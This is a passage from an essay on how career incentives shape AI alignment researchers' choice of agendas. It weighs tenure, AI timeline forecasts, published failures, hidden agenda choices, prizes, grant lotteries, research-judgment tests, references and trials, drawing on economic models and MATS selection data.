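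Both researchers had tenure when they changed direction, but they were also famous enough to find money and colleagues almost anywhere. Herding models predict that people with strong reputations will be freer to disagree, whether or not they have permanent jobs. A better comparison would be between two little-known researchers of similar ability, one with tenure and one without.

There is little sign in universities that tenure by itself leads people to neglected alignment agendas. In the 2025 conference count, which mostly reflects academics, only 0.6% of safety papers were on agent foundations, but many of those papers had student authors, who did not have secure jobs. Tenured professors may also choose a popular agenda for reasons other than protecting their careers, such as sincerely thinking that interpretability is more promising or never having considered agent foundations.

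### When few working years may remain

Tenure can protect slow, unusual work only if there is enough time to do it. The *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, reports that all contributors thought AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

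Other informed people expect a much longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), a discussion hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation was 2040.

In the tenure study, 85% of professors received tenure between 6 and 14 years after their doctorate. Someone who begins a five-year doctorate in 2027 might therefore get tenure between 2038 and 2046. If the AI Futures Project's forecast is right, tenure would come about ten years too late for them to influence how people build the first AI systems that outperform humans. If Erdil's forecast is right, it might come just in time or a few years late.

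In Holmström's model, people care less about their reputation when little of their career remains. If Ruth expects AI to replace alignment researchers within three years, she has less reason to please an evaluator who might hire her in ten. But short forecasts also make slow projects less valuable. To compare these effects, suppose there is a constant yearly chance that AI ends human alignment research, and ignore retirement:

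| | 5% chance each year | 30% chance each year |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of working years left | 20 | 3.3 |
| Chance of finishing a one-year project in time | 95% | 70% |
| Chance of finishing an eight-year project in time | 66% | 6% |

When the yearly chance rises from 5% to 30%, Ruth's future career becomes about one-sixth as long, so she has much less to lose from an odd choice. The one-year project remains worth trying, but the eight-year project becomes less than a tenth as likely to be finished. Short forecasts could therefore encourage quick, unusual experiments while discouraging slow theory, even if nobody fears losing a job. Starting a long project may still be worthwhile if AI systems can finish a theorist's work much faster.

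The leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organization with no wish to look conventional, turned to advocacy after concluding that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. More job security for their researchers wouldn't have addressed that concern.

A researcher who expects powerful AI soon may also hurry to join a company, because people there will build it and decide how to use it. Hiring managers' opinions could then matter more for a year or two, even as long-term reputation loses value. Ruth might choose interpretability work that is easy to judge because she thinks this is her last chance to join a company. Someone who mainly wants money could also hurry, if they expect human labor to be worth little afterward.

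Few people can be certain which forecast is right, and that uncertainty gives them a reason to keep caring about their careers. Suppose Ruth thinks her research career has an 80% chance of lasting two more years and a 20% chance of lasting thirty. Her expected career is 7.6 years, six of which come from the less likely possibility. If a good reputation is worth the same amount each year, hers is still worth about a quarter of what it would be if she were sure of a thirty-year career.

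## Changes to hiring and funding that could alter the incentives

Few alignment funders can offer permanent jobs, and longer grants seem to do little for researchers who still have to please their next employer. Evaluators could instead change what they look at and reward. Nobody has tested most of these changes in alignment, and some of them would work against each other.

### Making failures visible

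Some journals offer Registered Reports, accepting a study for its question and methods before anyone knows the results and publishing it even if it finds nothing. *Reputation, Risk, and Visibility* (Lukyanov, 2025) uses a mathematical model to study whether this makes scientists bolder. In the model, a researcher chooses once between a safe project that reveals nothing about ability and a risky one at which able researchers succeed more often. Evaluators' opinion of the researcher afterward determines the value of the rest of the researcher's career.

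Career concerns alone need not make a researcher cautious. Suppose evaluators think a senior researcher has an 80% chance of being able, and that able researchers succeed at a risky project 60% of the time and others 30%. Success would raise the researcher's reputation from 0.80 to 0.89, and failure would lower it to 0.70. The researcher's expected reputation is still 0.80, the same as with a safe project. If evaluators see every outcome, the researcher avoids the risk only when losing reputation hurts more than gaining the same amount helps.

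Researchers may also be cautious because failures often leave no public trace. Lukyanov assumes that such a failure is worth nothing to a career, which makes it worse than a failure people know about. If half of all failures go unseen, a risky project is worth only 0.64 on average to a researcher with a reputation of 0.80, while a safe one is still worth 0.80. For a researcher with a reputation of 0.20, the value of the risky project only falls to 0.16. Publishing failures should therefore embolden well-regarded researchers most. Their risky projects would then succeed less often, because they would start trying less promising ideas. A funder who didn't expect this might think the reform had gone wrong. These predictions are untested.

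They also depend heavily on the assumption about hidden failures. That assumption fits a fellow who spent a whole fellowship on one idea and has no results to show. But a senior researcher with six projects can leave out a failed one, and evaluators may not notice. If a hidden failure leaves that researcher's reputation at 0.80, hiding half of the failures makes the risky project worth 0.82, and publishing them all would remove the advantage. Publishing failures would then help newcomers and make established researchers slightly more cautious.

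Registered Reports also require reviewers to judge plans, which tends to count against unusual ideas. When MATS scored its fellows' research plans, the scores were almost unrelated to whether fellows later published and only weakly related to mentors' ratings (*Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?*). A public note explaining why a project failed needs no approval in advance, and a theorist can write one as easily as an experimenter can.

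### Hiding the choice of agenda

Showing evaluators more can also increase conformity. *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) distinguishes between seeing an expert's decision and seeing its results. Experts have a reason to use their own information when they expect evaluators to see only the results, but if evaluators also see the decision, experts may do whatever people expect of an able expert.

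Suppose Ruth, the newcomer, has to choose between agendas A and B, which are equally likely to be the better one. She is equally likely to be able or not. Able researchers always recognize A when it is better but can only guess when B is better, and everyone else always guesses. If evaluators see both her choice and the outcome, and assume she followed her own judgment, her reputation will be:

| Ruth's choice | Turns out right | Turns out wrong |
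|---|---|---|
| Agenda A | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Agenda B | 0.50 | 0 |

The researcher chooses agenda A even when she favors agenda B, because A is safer for her reputation. She is then right half the time, and evaluators learn nothing about her. If evaluators saw only whether she was right, and not which agenda she chose, her reputation would be 0.60 after a success and 0.40 after a failure. She would then follow her own judgment and be right 62.5% of the time.

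Hiding the choice from evaluators helps only when one option signals talent much more strongly than the other. If able researchers recognized B at least 75% of the time when it was better, Ruth could follow her judgment even with evaluators watching, and they would learn more by seeing her choice.

Prat mentions evidence that US pension funds did worse than mutual funds, although professionals monitored the pension funds closely. Pension investors discuss strategy with fund managers, while mutual fund investors mostly look at yearly returns. This fits the theory, but the two kinds of fund also differ in other ways.

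An alignment employer can't easily read Ruth's papers without learning her agenda, and it can't wait years to see which agenda was better. In Prat's model, as in Ben's case, visible decisions cause more conformity when results are hard to see. Hiding researchers' choice of agenda might therefore be most useful in fields where evaluators have little else to judge by. Employers could at least hide candidates' agendas from the people who grade their work tests.

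Fox and Van Weelden showed in *Costly transparency* that visible results can also lead experts to choose the option most likely to be right, even when the less likely option has much more at stake. Ben turned down a profitable long shot for the same reason.

### Prizes for past work

A prize that was larger for more important discoveries might make long shots attractive again. The closest theory is in Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025), *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice*, which models an expert advising an organization on whether to take a safe or a risky course. For example, if a success would raise a well-regarded expert's reputation by only 0.05, because people already expected it, and a failure would lower it by 0.15, the expert will recommend the risky course only if it has at least a 75% chance of working. A bonus for success worth as much to the expert as another 0.10 of reputation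 would lower that requirement to 50%.

Under the conditions Lukyanov and Vlasova consider most natural, experts become more cautious as their reputations rise, because they have more to lose from failure relative to what they gain from success. Other herding models predict the opposite, and stock analysts seem to have herded less after winning an award. Lukyanov and Vlasova acknowledge that the pattern reverses if successes become more informative as reputation rises, so it isn't clear which experts most need a bonus. They also found that extra layers of approval wouldn't change what experts recommend, but the organization would try fewer risky ideas and learn more slowly whose advice was good.

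A prize for past alignment research would have to be large. If a researcher gives up $100,000 a year for two years to try an idea with a 10% chance of winning, she needs a prize of $2 million to break even on average, and she still needs income in the meantime. The judges also have to recognize a success in an agenda that few people understand. And if only one person can win, contestants have a reason to exaggerate how much they differ, as forecasters do in newspaper contests.

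### Lotteries among fundable proposals

The British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences in the UK, has tried awarding its small research grants partly by lottery. Its fellows first check whether each proposal is good enough, and the Academy then draws lots among the roughly 60% that pass. Applications rose by about 70%, to more than 1,100 in a recent round. By January 2025, the scheme's recipients came from 112 institutions, and more than 40 were independent researchers. According to Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025), many more scholars from ethnic minorities were applying and winning, and rejected applicants accepted the outcome more readily.

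A funding lottery reduces the pressure to please reviewers once a proposal ranks high enough to enter. Suppose a funder has 20 grants for 100 proposals, and reviewers rank an unusual proposal 45th. It would normally get nothing, but it has a one-in-three chance in a lottery among the top 60. A proposal ranked 61st gets nothing either way, so applicants still have to satisfy reviewers enough to reach the top 60.

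The Academy's figures cover who applied and who won, so they don't show whether the research became more unusual. The grants were also only £10,000, far less than a year's salary for an alignment researcher. If a lottery attracts more applications, everyone's odds fall unless the budget grows. If reviewers can tell which of the 60 proposals are best, drawing lots wastes money on the others. Winning a lottery also gives the next employer weaker evidence of a researcher's ability than coming first would, and an unknown theorist might need that endorsement as much as the money.

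### Testing research judgment

Newcomers would depend less on easily judged projects if employers could test research judgment directly. MATS tried this when choosing fellows for summer 2026, when some of its empirical streams asked applicants to evaluate an invented research direction in an exercise called the nanobot scenario.

In MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, mentors ranked 47% of the applicants whose test answers exceeded expectations and 12% of those whose answers fell below them. A ranked applicant outscored an unranked one on the test 63% of the time. MATS's standard application score did about as well (62%) for the same 393 people. The two scores were almost uncorrelated, so the test seems to measure something the standard score doesn't capture. By a rough calculation, combining them would raise the rate to about 68%.

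But the test predicts mentors' choices, and nobody yet knows whether it also predicts good research. Mentors apparently saw the results, so the test may predict their choices partly because they relied on it. MATS also caught 24 people misusing AI tools. On average they scored as well as the top group, and mentors ranked only three of them. Others may have cheated without being noticed.

The people who write the scoring guide decide what counts as good judgment. An applicant who thinks the invented direction is misguided from the start might be right and still score badly. Researchers from several agendas could write the guide together to reduce this risk. For its winter 2027 program, MATS moved its assessments of research judgment to an earlier, central stage for empirical applicants. Tracking the later work of those it accepts would show whether high scorers do better research.

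### References and trials

Some employers told MATS that every fellow should leave with a standard evaluation from their mentor, covering research judgment, speed, communication and independence. A hiring manager with no interest in a fellow's theory could still learn whether the fellow thinks clearly and needs little supervision.

*The Standardized Letter of Recommendation* (Liu, Minsky et al., 2007) studied a letter used to choose interns and found its seven rating scales satisfactorily reliable. Ratings of knowledge and analytical skills best predicted which applicants got a place. But MATS mentors' ratings mostly reflect one overall impression, so employers may not learn much more from a longer form.

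References may also help applicants get into a program more than they help predict who will do well. According to MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*, mentors ranked 19.6% of summer 2026 applicants who had a reference from an AI safety organization, compared with 7.2% of the others. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* found that, in an earlier cohort, adding such references to MATS reviewers' scores did not improve predictions of mentors' later ratings. This comparison covered only 59 fellows, all of whom had already been admitted.

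One mentor's personal knowledge of applicants can matter a great deal. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* reports that 14 people trained by Neel Nanda failed to qualify on the standard score. Eight of them (57%) still earned a ranking, compared with 19% of all empirical applicants who reached the mentors. Nanda may have seen talent that the score missed. He also runs his own selection process, so he may have ranked some of them himself. An equally good applicant he had never met would not have had that chance.

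Standard references would give more fellows this kind of support, but they would also give mentors more power. MATS already relies on what it calls a "chain of trust", in which advisers select mentors and mentors select fellows. If every employer read the same evaluation, a mentor who considered working on agent foundations a sign of poor judgment could damage a fellow's prospects everywhere with one low mark. Fellows who expected this would have a new reason to conform. A second evaluation from someone with a different agenda would help, as would a record of how accurate each mentor's past evaluations were.

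Employers can avoid relying on references by working with candidates directly, but they disagree about how long this should take. Some find even a three-month fellowship too short. Others suggested four-week trials, which would let them see four to five times as many people but would produce less research. According to MATS (2025), Nanda's stream planned a five-week online trial for 2026 with about 32 people, of whom about eight would continue.

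Short trials give more unknown researchers a chance, but they favor quick results. If a researcher has a 70% chance of producing something in five weeks with an experiment and a 10% chance with theory, she would be unwise to spend the trial on theory.

The MATS residency is closer to a long trial. It is meant for work on foundational questions that take years, doesn't require a doctorate or a long publication record, and has a track for people developing new agendas. Applicants to that track describe what they will do in the first 90 days and what evidence would make them change course or stop. If Ruth said in advance what would count against her idea, stopping would look less like incompetence. The 90-day plan could still favor agendas that allow early tests, and every applicant needs two references. Residents selected from the autumn 2026 applications will start in early 2027, so it is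 too soon to judge the results.

### A separate community for the hardest problems

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth proposes recruiting physicists into a mostly separate community, which would change who evaluates the research. He wants its members to encourage one another's progress on the hardest problems, and he thinks this has already happened to a very limited extent at ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory. Most people he met there seemed to see ways to approach these problems, and many were making progress. This is his impression of people who chose to attend, so it doesn't show that the setting made them bolder.

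A separate community could protect Ruth from reputational herding if its members respected people who tried hard problems and failed. But it could also develop its own fashions, and because it would have fewer evaluators, a newcomer who disagreed with them would have fewer places to go. Its members would also have less contact with experimenters who might find their mistakes.

Separation would also conflict with standard references. Company managers wouldn't know the new community's referees, so its members would find it harder to get other jobs. Dedicated conferences and funding would carry less of this risk if the theorists kept publishing where the rest of the field could read and criticize their work.

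### What to try while people disagree

People who think career concerns push researchers into conventional work have reason to try most of these changes, especially secure funding and a separate community. Those who think researchers cluster where progress is possible may want no change, or only better ways to test neglected agendas. If careers instead reward being different, prizes for originality would worsen the problem, and evaluators should give more credit to researchers who check and extend other people's ideas.

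Publishing failures makes sense on all three views. It gives a fellow something to show for a risky project that failed, warns others away from approaches that don't work, and makes it harder to build a reputation on a novel agenda that never produces anything. A short note takes a few days to write. Publishing failures might make established researchers more cautious, but they are the people whose careers a failure would harm least.

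Tests of research judgment would also be useful whichever view is right, provided the scores turn out to predict good research and graders don't know the applicants' agendas. Such tests could help employers find able people with unusual ideas, choose among hundreds of applicants who want to work on a popular agenda, and recognize those who disagree only to get attention.

A small lottery would be worth running mainly as an experiment. If a funder drew lots only among proposals near its cutoff, it would lose little even if its reviewers were good judges. The winners and losers would be similar on average, so comparing them a few years later would show what the money achieved and whether the losers had moved to more conventional agendas. One funder probably makes too few such grants to detect a modest difference, so several funders would have to pool their results.
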